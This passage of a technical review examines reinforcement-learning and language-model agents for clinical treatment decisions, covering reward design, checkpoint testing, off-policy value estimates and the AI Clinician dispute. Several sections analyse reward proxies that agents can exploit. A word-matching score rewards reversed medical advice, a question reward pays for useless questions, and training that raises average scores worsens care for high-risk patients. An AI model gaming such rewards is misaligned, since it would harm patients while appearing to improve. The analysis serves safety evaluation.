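| λ = 0.2 | −0.091 | 0.446 | 4.10 | 31% |

Murphy and Saenz consider λ = 0.1 the best calibrated because the agent averaged 2.67 questions, close to the oracle's 2.77. But if 62% of attempts had one question, the others must have averaged more than five, in a task with only six findings. On this evidence, the agent had not learned when to stop asking questions.

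The agent with λ = 0.03 did best for patients at high risk of a clot by treating aggressively after a single question. That policy would harm patients at high risk of bleeding, but the results do not list them separately. No setting changed the overall value much. Even the oracle gains only 0.075 over giving every patient the same treatment, so asking questions can add little value in this task.

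### Losing good habits, and failing to repair bad ones

Developers usually train a language model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. In refill triage, this supervised training taught the agent to question patients carefully, and reinforcement learning then undid much of it:

| | Overall value | High-risk value | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
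| After supervised training | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then outcome-only training | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then training with information credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

For the seven high-risk patients, supervised training made the agent better and reinforcement learning made it worse. A developer who looked only at the overall value would conclude the reverse. In a real clinic, the questions the agent failed to ask might be about kidney function or side effects. Information credit did not prevent the loss, although it had seemed to help in diagnosis.

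Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning can fill a gap in the examples. When they removed every high-risk diagnosis example, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no successful attempt to reinforce. When they kept 30% of these examples, the agent chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. Its overall score was good, at 0.337, but it scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients among the 200 test cases.

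Training with information credit raised the high-risk value to 0.092, but high-risk support fell from 1.00 to 0.14. The agent made fewer of the worst mistakes but almost stopped finding the best treatment. Training the two phases separately gave a high-risk value of 0.040 and support of 0.36, and the agent asked low-risk patients far too many questions. Adding the missing examples to the supervised data seems more dependable than relying on reinforcement learning to discover them.

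Apart from the main diagnosis comparison, all of these results come from single training runs of one small model. They show that the failures can happen, but not how often they would in larger models.

### Choosing among a language model's proposals

Developers can keep outcome training from weakening a language model's habits by not applying it to the language model. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) took this approach with R-LLMC, a sepsis system described in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model only to imitate clinicians' doses in MIMIC-III, and used a method similar to implicit Q-learning to train a separate numerical network to estimate the long-term value of each dose.

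Every four hours, the language model reads the patient's measurements as text and proposes eight treatments from the usual grid of 25 vasopressor and fluid combinations. The value network gives two estimates of each proposal's value. The system sets aside proposals whose estimates differ too much, then recommends the remaining proposal with the highest value. A second language model writes an explanation after the choice, so persuasive wording cannot influence the dose.

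Because the model must answer with two digits from 0 to 4, Pei and colleagues can calculate its exact probability for all 25 treatments. The final policy also has an exact formula. If *F*(*a*) is the probability that one proposal ranks no higher than treatment *a*, and *F*⁻(*a*) the probability that it ranks strictly lower, the system recommends *a* with probability

$$\pi(a)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8$$

These safeguards only partly limit what the system can recommend. If the language model proposes a treatment 5% of the time and the value network ranks it first, the system will recommend it 34% of the time. If all eight proposals fail the disagreement test, the system drops the test and considers all of them. Pei and colleagues describe the test as a preference rather than a safety constraint, and the system has no separate dose limit.

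The reward depends only on survival, so it includes no penalty for excess fluid. In the paper's demonstration, the system recommends more high-volume fluid for a patient who has already received a lot and has stable blood pressure and normal lactate. A reviewer then lowers the dose.

The team estimated each policy's value on 500 held-out patients, on a scale where survival is worth 1 and death −1:

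| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model without training | 0.181 | 0.308 |
| Language model that imitates clinicians | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| Best of eight proposals | 1.022 | 0.678 |
| Best of eight with disagreement test (R-LLMC) | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| R-LLMC with a small numerical network in place of the language model | 0.880 | 0.711 |

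R-LLMC's advantage over the clinicians was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues say that the values are not estimates of mortality. If they were, a value of 0.881 would mean that at most 6% of patients die, compared with 15.2% in the records, and better dosing of two treatments is very unlikely to reduce deaths by that much.

Other rows show how unstable the estimates are. A model that imitates clinicians should score about as well as they do, but its doubly robust estimate is −0.108. The estimate for unfiltered selection, 1.022, is higher than the best possible result. After reweighting, the 500 patients' records provided about as much information on R-LLMC as two patients' records would. At a hospital in Beijing, where the team tested only the vasopressor doses, the advantage shrank to 0.058 and the interval included zero.

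The small numerical network did as well as the language model, so the estimated gain came from the selection step, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge. On their evidence, a language model makes the recommendation easier for a clinician to read but does not choose better doses.

### Rewards for following a protocol

Some developers reward the way an agent conducts a consultation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system called DoctorAgent-RL with GRPO. Another language model plays the patient, working from a hidden case description based on real consultations. The reward has three parts:

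| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Up to 5 for the diagnosis and 5 for the treatment advice |
| Information | +1 for each question the patient answers, −2 for each one the patient refuses |
| Protocol compliance | −2 for a badly formed question, −5 for no diagnosis within the turn limit |

"Protocol" here means asking one question at a time and finishing on time. An agent can follow it perfectly and still recommend a dangerous drug. The accuracy score is meant to penalize such advice, but it is based only on the words the advice shares with the reference answer. If the correct advice is "give insulin", then "do not give insulin" contains both words and earns 3.3 of the 5 points. Feng and colleagues chose word matching to prevent the agent from exploiting the reward, and it removes the need for a model-based judge in training, but it is a poor measure of safety because one word can reverse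 the meaning of the advice.

Murphy and Saenz penalize the agent for asking questions, while Feng and colleagues reward it for questions that get answered. Nine answered questions earn 9 points, almost as much as a perfect diagnosis and treatment plan. DoctorAgent-RL asked a relatively large number of questions, which Feng and colleagues interpret as thoroughness, but the reward would encourage the same behaviour even if the later questions were useless.

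The finished system scored 53.9 out of 100 on simulated consultations, 6.5 points more than the version trained only to imitate doctors. The team then let 20 real patients consult it online about their health problems. Its diagnosis exactly matched the correct one for 14 of them, or 70%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. The rate also does not show whether the other six patients received harmful advice.

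### Wrong units and wrong doses

A numerical policy picks from a fixed list of doses, but a language model that writes freely can produce any number with any unit. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) tested language models as insulin controllers for simulated patients with diabetes. The models sometimes matched or beat agents trained with reinforcement learning when the prompt included clinical knowledge. But their written reasoning contained unit mismatches and led to unsafe doses.

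A mismatch in units can be lethal. Laboratories report glucose in either mg/dL or mmol/L, and the numbers differ by a factor of 18. A reading of 90 mg/dL is normal and needs no extra insulin, but 90 mmol/L would be an extreme emergency, so an agent that confuses the two may recommend a massive dose.

Language models also make errors in ordinary written advice. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) found that some models omitted dosing guidance or got it wrong, and some suggested a route of administration unsuited to acute illness. Nearly all failed to state a target for blood pressure or glucose. Those models are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

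Developers can prevent the language model from setting the final dose on its own. R-LLMC restricts it to five levels of each drug. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model learns insulin dosing from an agent trained with reinforcement learning, and a fixed safety layer applies patient-specific limits to every dose before it reaches the pump. In simulation, this combination had fewer catastrophic failures than the original agent. A limit will stop an 18-fold error but may let a doubled dose through. The titration task of Murphy and Saenz doesn't test such errors because the agent never writes a dose.

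### What simulated patients and model-based graders leave untested

Simulated patients are usually easier to treat than real ones. In Feng and colleagues' system, the hidden case descriptions include extra symptoms derived from the correct diagnosis. This fills gaps in the original consultations but probably makes the patients more typical of their disease. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated patients lack the emotions and inconsistent accounts of real ones. The insulin study leaves sensor noise, missing data and unpredictable patient behaviour for later work.

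A language model often grades the results too. DoctorAgent-RL, its simulated patient and the judge of its final test scores all come from the same family of models, Qwen2.5. If these models share an error about a drug, the agent can recommend the drug without the simulated patient objecting or the judge deducting marks. The medical model Baichuan-M2 also uses a language model to generate its rubrics, the criteria for scoring an answer, according to a comparison in *ResidencyRL* (2026). Doctors can write the rubrics instead, but a model usually still decides whether an answer meets them. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which describes another agent trained to question patients, lists its model-based judge as a limitation and calls the judge's scores a proxy for human expertise.

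Unreliable answers from patients would still be a problem with human graders. A real patient may forget a bleeding ulcer or get a drug's name wrong, so a careful doctor asks again in different words or checks the notes. In Murphy and Saenz's simulator, the first answer is always right, and a repeated question carries a penalty of 0.03 and reveals nothing, so training there teaches the agent not to double-check.

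## Validation checkpoints during training

An agent can become less safe while its average reward rises, as the refill-triage agent did when training led it to ask fewer questions. A developer who tests only the finished policy may not be able to tell when safety began to decline. It is safer to save checkpoints at regular intervals and test each one before training continues.

### A checkpoint procedure

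At each checkpoint, the developer can take these steps:

1. Freeze the policy, together with any mask or filter that will run with it, so that every test applies to the same system.
2. Estimate its value on patients whose records played no part in training.
3. Run the hazard scenarios and count the dangerous recommendations.
4. Compare the results for high-risk patients with those at earlier checkpoints, and compare the doses and dose changes with those of clinicians.
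5. Decide whether to continue, revise, stop or revert.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Value is rising and every safety check passes | Continue |
| A safety check fails that an earlier checkpoint passed | Revert to that checkpoint, then revise the reward, limits or data |
| Value has stopped rising | Stop, and keep the best checkpoint that passed |
| Every checkpoint fails the same check | Revise, since more training is unlikely to help |

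Developers should set the pass marks before training starts, because they may be tempted to relax one when a promising checkpoint narrowly misses it. They should also keep the safety checks separate from the estimated value. If both go into one score, a large gain for common patients can hide a new danger for rare ones.

Some checks should be done before training. Murphy and Saenz first measured how much better the best possible policy performs than giving every patient the same decision. In their diagnosis task the gain was 0.161, so there was something for the agent to learn. They then tested whether the untrained model ever handled a case well, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. The model passed both checks, but training on outcomes alone still made it worse on high-risk cases.

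### Separate patients for training, selection and testing

A developer needs one set of patients to train the policy, another to choose a checkpoint (the validation set), and a third for the final test. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, split intensive-care stays 70/15/15 among the three sets. All of a patient's records should go into the same set. Otherwise, the test set will include hours that closely resemble adjacent hours from the same patient in the training data.

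The validation set can't also serve as the test set, because the best checkpoint's score is partly luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 5.6 points too high on average. In practice, every checkpoint is evaluated on the same patients, so the errors are similar and the bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The insulin system GLUCOSE had this problem because its developers chose among 200 models using their test patients.

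Pei and colleagues reserved their 500 test patients for the final evaluation of their sepsis system. They used one network to select doses and separate networks, chosen on validation data, to estimate the policy's value. If one network did both, overrating a dose would make the policy more likely to recommend it and would also inflate the policy's estimated value.

A test set can be used for only one final test. If the developer sees a poor result, changes the reward and tests again on the same patients, those patients have become a validation set, and the final test needs new patients.

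### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

Developers can't try each checkpoint on patients, so they rely on off-policy evaluation. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. For patient *i*, the weight multiplies one ratio for every step:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

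Here π is the new policy, π<sub>b</sub> is the behaviour policy and *G*<sub>i</sub> is the total reward patient *i* received. The method needs complete treatment histories and an estimate of how likely clinicians were to choose each dose.

Its main weakness is that the weights soon become extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely as clinicians to choose each of a patient's 14 recorded doses, that patient's weight is 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384. If it is half as likely, the weight is 1/16,384. If the policy picks one dose with certainty at each step, a single disagreement with clinicians makes a patient's weight zero. If such a policy agrees with clinicians at 60% of steps, independently at each step, it will match all 14 doses for only about one patient in 1,300.

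Researchers usually soften the policy by giving a small probability to doses it doesn't recommend, and many also cap the importance weights. Both changes make the estimate steadier, but it then applies to a slightly different policy.

The effective sample size shows how badly the weights are concentrated:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted patients is 100. If one patient has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, it falls to 8.5. It measures only how evenly the weights are spread, so a high value doesn't show that the estimate is right.

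Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these weights. It trains a network to predict the total reward after each dose if the new policy makes every later decision, repeating this update:

$$Q_{h+1}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_h(s',a')$$

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_1^{i})\,Q_H(s_1^{i},a)$$

The first line is the Bellman equation with the policy's own choice in place of the maximum. The second averages the predictions after *H* rounds over the *m* patients' starting states. FQE needs only individual steps (a state, a dose, a reward and the next state), not the behaviour policy. Its weakness is that the network has to extrapolate the value of any dose that clinicians rarely gave, and may make the same error that led the agent to choose that dose.

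Doubly robust estimation starts with a prediction, which may come from FQE, and uses the weights to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl[\hat V(s_1^{i})+\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\,\omega_t^{i}\bigl(r_t^{i}+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}^{i})-\hat Q(s_t^{i},a_t^{i})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The weight ω is the product of the ratios up to step *t*, divided by its average across patients. The term in round brackets is the difference between what happened next and what was predicted. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the behaviour policy or the predicted values are right, which is why it is called doubly robust.

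In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, and a large weight multiplies the error. Suppose the network predicts a value of 50 for a patient's last dose, the patient dies, which scores −100, and the patient's weight is 100 times the average. In a test set of 500, that one death lowers the estimate by 30 points. This instability explains how the doubly robust estimate for one of Pei and colleagues' policies could exceed the best possible result.

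None of the three methods removes confounding.

### Which estimate picks the best policy

To choose a checkpoint, a developer only needs the estimates to rank policies correctly. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in one of the earlier studies of model selection for healthcare. They trained 96 policies in a sepsis simulator, varying the network's size, the learning rate and the number of training rounds, so part of the task was to choose when to stop. Because they had the simulator, they could calculate each policy's true value and compare the rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

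| Method | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of the patient | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, using fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |
| The agent's own value estimates or training error | Below 0.3 |

The last row is the most useful for setting up checkpoints. The figures training programs normally display were nearly useless for choosing a policy. The doubly robust method did worse than either of the methods it combines, and the policy it ranked first sometimes scored more than 0.5 below the best policy on a scale from −1 to 1.

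FQE is slow because it trains a new series of networks for every candidate policy. Tang and Wiens therefore used WIS to narrow the 96 policies to 24 and ran FQE only on those. The combined method chose policies at least as good as those chosen by FQE alone, except when the validation set had only around 500 patients.

These results probably overstate how well all the methods perform. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so the records covered every treatment well, and no measurements were missing. When Tang and Wiens also tried records from near-optimal treatment, which varied less, the choices became slightly worse.

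Sun and Tang later compared the methods on MIMIC-III, where nobody knows the true values. They trained sepsis policies that make a decision every one, two, four or eight hours and tested each on records divided into steps of each length. A survivor scored 100 and a patient who died scored 0, so the clinicians' value of 94.09 is simply their patients' survival rate. These are four of the policies:

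| Policy's time step | Records' time step | WIS | Effective sample size | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 96.88 | 2.19 | 94.55 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 96.44 | 16.05 | 93.13 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 91.14 | 21.83 | 95.47 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 94.12 | 431.44 | 95.32 |

The estimate that the first policy would cut deaths from 5.9% to 3.1% carries only about as much information as two patients' records, although the test set has over 2,700. The second policy scores better than the clinicians on WIS but worse on FQE, and the third does the opposite. The policy with by far the most data behind it scored almost the same as the clinicians on WIS.

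On the validation patients, WIS estimates were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one supported by very little evidence. To avoid this, Sun and Tang chose the policy with the highest WIS estimate among those whose effective sample size reached a minimum.

Policies that met the minimum on the validation patients did not always meet it on the test patients. The first policy in the table had to reach 70 in validation but reached only 2.19 in testing. Nine of the 16 policies selected from this type of agent fell below their minimum in testing. Sun and Tang set the minimums by hand and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

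The FQE intervals in the study are also too narrow to trust. For one policy, the 95% interval ran from 94.69 to 94.90, which excludes the estimate itself, 94.38. Resampling patients measures how much the result depends on who was in the test set, but it can't detect an error in the network that scores every patient.

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, describes evaluation across healthcare studies as largely inconsistent and calls for a standard benchmark. Until there is one, it seems sensible to report weighted importance sampling (WIS) with its effective sample size alongside fitted Q evaluation (FQE), and to treat a disagreement between them as a reason not to promote the checkpoint.

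### Hazard scenarios and the retrained AI Clinician

Hazard scenarios test directly for dangerous decisions. Festor and colleagues built a set for the AI Clinician and used the results to retrain it. They followed the safety-engineering method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), in which developers alternate between defining hazards and changing the model.

Clinical experts defined four scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid. Mean arterial pressure is abbreviated to MAP, and both are in mmHg:

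| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

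The original AI Clinician made fewer dangerous decisions than clinicians in three of the scenarios. In the low-CVP scenario, the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors don't agree on exact cut-offs for low and high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so the p-values are probably too small.

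The team then added a 30-point penalty to the reward wherever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions, and retrained the system. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy.

| | Dangerous decisions | Share of all 984,269 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
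| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The retrained system made 12% fewer dangerous decisions than clinicians, and about half of that improvement was already present before retraining. It also recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, possibly to treat low blood pressure that clinicians had left untreated.

The improvement is small for hazards the team calls "obviously" dangerous. Most of the 984,269 decisions involved patients who met none of the four conditions. When a dangerous decision was possible, the retrained system still made one about an eighth of the time.

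The way the AI Clinician groups patients may explain why the penalty had so little effect. If the retrained system kept the original 750 groups, it had to recommend the same dose to everyone in a group. Suppose a tenth of a group have a MAP below 55 and the rest need no treatment. The average penalty for recommending nothing is then only 3 points, so the agent will still recommend nothing if treating the whole group would lose more. A fixed rule that checks each patient's blood pressure would have stopped all 18,929 decisions.

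Festor and colleagues conclude that the system became safer without a substantial loss of performance, but the estimated values aren't enough to establish this. As they point out, the retrained system's value should be lower anyway, because it includes the new penalties and the original's doesn't. Scoring both policies with the original reward would have shown how much survival value was lost in retraining.

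The values are also hard to believe. On the original scale from −100 to +100, a value of 0 would mean that about half the clinicians' patients died, and a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients died under the AI Clinician.

The team counted dangerous decisions in the training data, for the same four scenarios it had just penalised. The count shows that the penalty changed the policy in the intended direction. To test whether the system had become safer more generally, the team would have needed new patients and some hazards not included in the reward.

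### What expert-defined scenarios cannot establish

A policy can pass every scenario and still be dangerous in a way the scenarios don't cover. Festor and colleagues name several hazards they left out, including giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. None of their four scenarios tests how fast a dose changes, so a policy could swing between no vasopressor and a very high dose without failing, provided the patient's blood pressure was in the normal range. Jia and colleagues had found this kind of swing in a similar agent two years earlier, so a checkpoint needs a separate check on dose changes.

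Sharp thresholds cause errors in both directions. A vasopressor dose of 0.6 µg/kg/min for a patient with a blood pressure of 110 passes, although it is probably harmful. A dose of 0.7 at a pressure of 96 fails, even if the doctor is deliberately keeping the pressure high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly, so a lower count than the clinicians' doesn't prove better judgement.

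The scenarios also include only conditions that patients reached under their doctors' care. A policy that gives more fluid from the start will lead to different conditions later, and the records may hold few examples of them. Finally, the study did not examine whether patients did better after decisions it classed as safe.

### When further training undoes a safety gain

Murphy and Saenz saved their language-model agents every 20 training steps, up to step 60. In the diagnosis task, the version that learned to ask and to decide in separate phases looked best at step 40:

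| | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| High-risk value | 0.248 | 0.158 |
| High-risk support | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Moderate-risk support | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Questions per case | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Murphy and Saenz describe the result of 0.248 at step 40 as optimistic because they chose that step by looking at the test set. The fall in high-risk support from 1.00 to 0.50 is a change in only one case, so the two checkpoints may be equally good on high-risk patients.

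By step 40, support among low-risk cases had fallen from 0.48 to 0.04 because the agent kept asking questions when it should have stopped, so this checkpoint was not clearly the safer choice for these patients either. A developer who picked checkpoints by high-risk value alone would have missed the drop.

In refill triage, the agent had a high-risk value of 0.195 after supervised training. At an early checkpoint in later training, the agent given credit for informative questions still scored 0.205, while the agent trained only on outcomes had dropped to −0.007. With further training the gap nearly disappeared, and the two agents finished at 0.043 and 0.032, respectively.

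A rule that the value for high-risk patients must not fall below its starting level would have rejected both final versions. For outcome-only training, it would also have rejected the early checkpoint, leaving the developer with the supervised agent. The other agent's early checkpoint would have passed, but the case for keeping it is weak because 0.205 is barely above the starting value of 0.195 and the test set had seven high-risk patients.

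Murphy and Saenz also check how the agent reached its decisions. They look for agents that commit after one question, choose emergency treatment without evidence for it, or overuse a middle option that is acceptable for most patients. These checks can reveal a problem before it affects the average, because every case, even a low-risk one, provides evidence about the agent's habits. Murphy and Saenz plan to choose checkpoints on a separate validation set and keep an untouched test set.

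### How many high-risk cases a checkpoint needs

Suppose an agent handles *n* high-risk cases without a dangerous error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30. The exact bounds show how little a small test can rule out:

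| High-risk cases with no error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 (diagnosis test set) | 78% |
| 7 (refill-triage test set) | 35% |
| 14 (larger diagnosis test set) | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer needs about 300 test cases without an error to show that the agent's error rate is probably below 1%. Even 1% may be too high, because at that rate a system advising on 10,000 high-risk decisions a year would make 100 dangerous recommendations. If the agent makes one error in 300 cases, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 1.6%, and the developer would need roughly 470 cases with no more than that one error to bring the bound back to 1%.

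Only two of the 60 diagnosis cases were high-risk. At that rate, developers would have to draw about 9,000 cases at random to find 300 high-risk ones. They can easily generate high-risk patients directly in a simulator or search for them in hospital records, though they may have to combine records from several hospitals to find enough.

The cases must also be independent. Murphy and Saenz ran each case 12 times, but 24 attempts at two cases still test only two patients. Hourly decisions for the same patient are not independent either. If 30 patients supply ten decisions each, and errors within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 decisions provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 5%.

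Repeated testing weakens the bound as well. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. If a developer tests ten equally flawed checkpoints on separate sets of 300 cases and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The chosen checkpoint therefore has to pass again on 300 cases that were not used to select it.

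## Errors that retrospective testing hides, and tests with patients

Before training, developers convert each hospital record into a sequence of states, doses and rewards, and they usually convert the test patients' records in the same way. If the conversion distorts the order of events, they train and test the agent on the same distortion. A policy can therefore do well on thousands of held-out patients and still fail at the bedside, where events happen in their real order.

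### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Critics of the AI Clinician raised this possibility soon after its publication. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) questioned how the system represented patients and how its developers evaluated it. Komorowski and colleagues published a point-by-point reply within months.

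The critics' most striking evidence came from the original study, whose developers had built 500 versions of their patient model. In most versions, a policy that never gave any drug scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues found it implausible that leaving patients with sepsis untreated would help them.

Komorowski and colleagues blamed weighted importance sampling for the no-drug policy's score. The method relies on patients whom doctors treated much as the policy would have, so it scores the no-drug policy on patients who received no drugs, and they were the healthiest.

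Suppose 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs and have a 95% survival rate. The other 40 are severely ill, receive drugs and have a 50% survival rate. The clinicians' score, calculated from all 100 patients, is 54 on the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100. The no-drug policy scores 90, but that score is calculated only from the mildly ill patients and includes no information about severely ill patients who go untreated.

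This explains the odd result, but it also means the method can rank a dangerous policy above the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues argued that their policy had not benefited in this way, because it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. That is a good answer to the criticism that the system had learned to leave patients untreated. But the policy's score still came mainly from patients whose doctors happened to treat them as it recommended, and those patients may have been healthier for other reasons.

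Jeter and colleagues went further and claimed that the weighting taught the agent to avoid treating very ill patients. This seems mistaken, because the agent learned from counts of what followed each dose. The developers used the weights only afterwards, when they estimated each policy's value and picked the best one.

The critics also asked for evidence that the patient model fitted the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million courses of illness under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average course lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 in the records.

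The test is too easy to support their claim that these results are very accurate, because a model that puts every patient in a single state would also pass it. Suppose 1,000 patients have 14,420 steps in total and 225 of the patients die. The one-state model gives every step a 1.56% chance of death and a 5.37% chance of discharge, which is enough to reproduce the 22.5% mortality and the average course of 14.42 steps. The policy depends on what the model predicts when the dose changes, which the simulation did not check.

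Jeter and colleagues then tried to rebuild the system. They used the records of 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided them into one-hour steps. Their agent recommended no treatment for one patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a fraction of the patients, and that one "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing. They added that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, so the record probably lacked some important fact. The critics had also included only patients who received both treatments, which left out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all.

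The reply is right that the example is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. The later hazard tests by Festor and colleagues are better evidence, and in those the original system left very low blood pressure untreated less often than clinicians did. The two sides also disagree about whether the code was available. Jeter and colleagues wrote in February 2019 that they had asked for it in October and still could not get it, while Komorowski and colleagues say they put it online in January and told everyone who had asked.

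The other main objections were these:

| Objection | Reply | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of important variables does not explain individual recommendations | Agreed, but it was meant to compare the system with clinicians overall | How to explain a single dose |
| The second database seems to have an 83.5% rate of sepsis | The rate is about 10.4% if the count includes patients without antibiotics or cultures | Whether the excluded hospitals differed |
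| Two-thirds of patients received no vasopressor, so they did not need the system | Doctors may start vasopressors too late | Whether earlier low doses help |
| The system may give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure | Practice varies, and the system may have learned some wrong decisions | Whether those doses do harm |
| Four-hour steps hide rapid changes | Four hours is "quite coarse", but it was a compromise with the available data | How much harm the long steps do |

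In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in one of their own results. They had plotted mortality against each patient's average gap between the dose received and the dose the system recommended, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. In the reply they added up the absolute gaps instead.

The objection about four-hour steps has held up best. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within four hours. The average pressure looks normal, so the doctor appears to have given a vasopressor to someone who didn't need it, and the agent may learn to do the same. Vasopressors act almost at once, so this could happen often.

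### When a later measurement seems to explain an earlier dose

How developers pair measurements with doses can make this worse. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 52 mmHg at 08:30, and a nurse starts norepinephrine at 08:40. The pressure is 66 at 09:30, 74 at 10:30 and 76 at 11:30. The average of these readings from 08:00 to 12:00 is 67.

Many sepsis studies pair that average with the dose from the same four hours. This trains the agent as if the nurse gave norepinephrine in response to a pressure of 67. But three of the four readings came after the drug and were higher because of it, including the 11:30 reading, taken almost three hours after the nurse's decision.

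In use, the agent could never have this information in time. The average for 08:00 to 12:00 exists only at 12:00, and by then the agent has to recommend a dose for the *next* four hours. The correction is to pair the measurements from each window with the dose from the window after it:

| | Measurements from | Dose from |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 08:00–12:00 | 08:00–12:00 |
| Corrected | 08:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 |

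In code, this means shifting the doses by one step. Sun and Tang already use the corrected pairing in their sepsis study, matching each state with the treatment given in the following window.

In *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, May 2026), Shengpu Tang and three colleagues measured the effect of the error. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that they examined contained it, including one of Tang's own. Policies trained on misaligned records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states.

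In simulations based on clinical data, the misaligned policies left mortality unchanged, while the corrected ones lowered it by 8–10%. Emory's account does not specify whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points. At the AI Clinician's mortality of 22.5%, a relative reduction of 8–10% would be about 2 percentage points. Simulated deaths depend on a patient model, so the result is better evidence that alignment matters than of how many lives a corrected policy would save.

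Tang warns that testing will not reveal the error if developers misalign the test records too. Each dose in those records is also paired with measurements that partly reflect its effects, so the policy looks good in testing for the same wrong reason as in training.

### Why shifting the doses does not restore the order of events

The correction ensures that each state contains only information available before the decision period starts. It can't restore the order of events within a window, because averaging has discarded that order.

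Take a patient on an insulin infusion whose glucose averages 150 mg/dL from 08:00 to 12:00. At 12:20 it is 240, and at 12:34 a nurse raises the insulin rate from 2 to 5 units per hour. Glucose then falls to 210 at 13:30, 180 at 14:30 and 160 at 15:30, so the average for the second window is 198.

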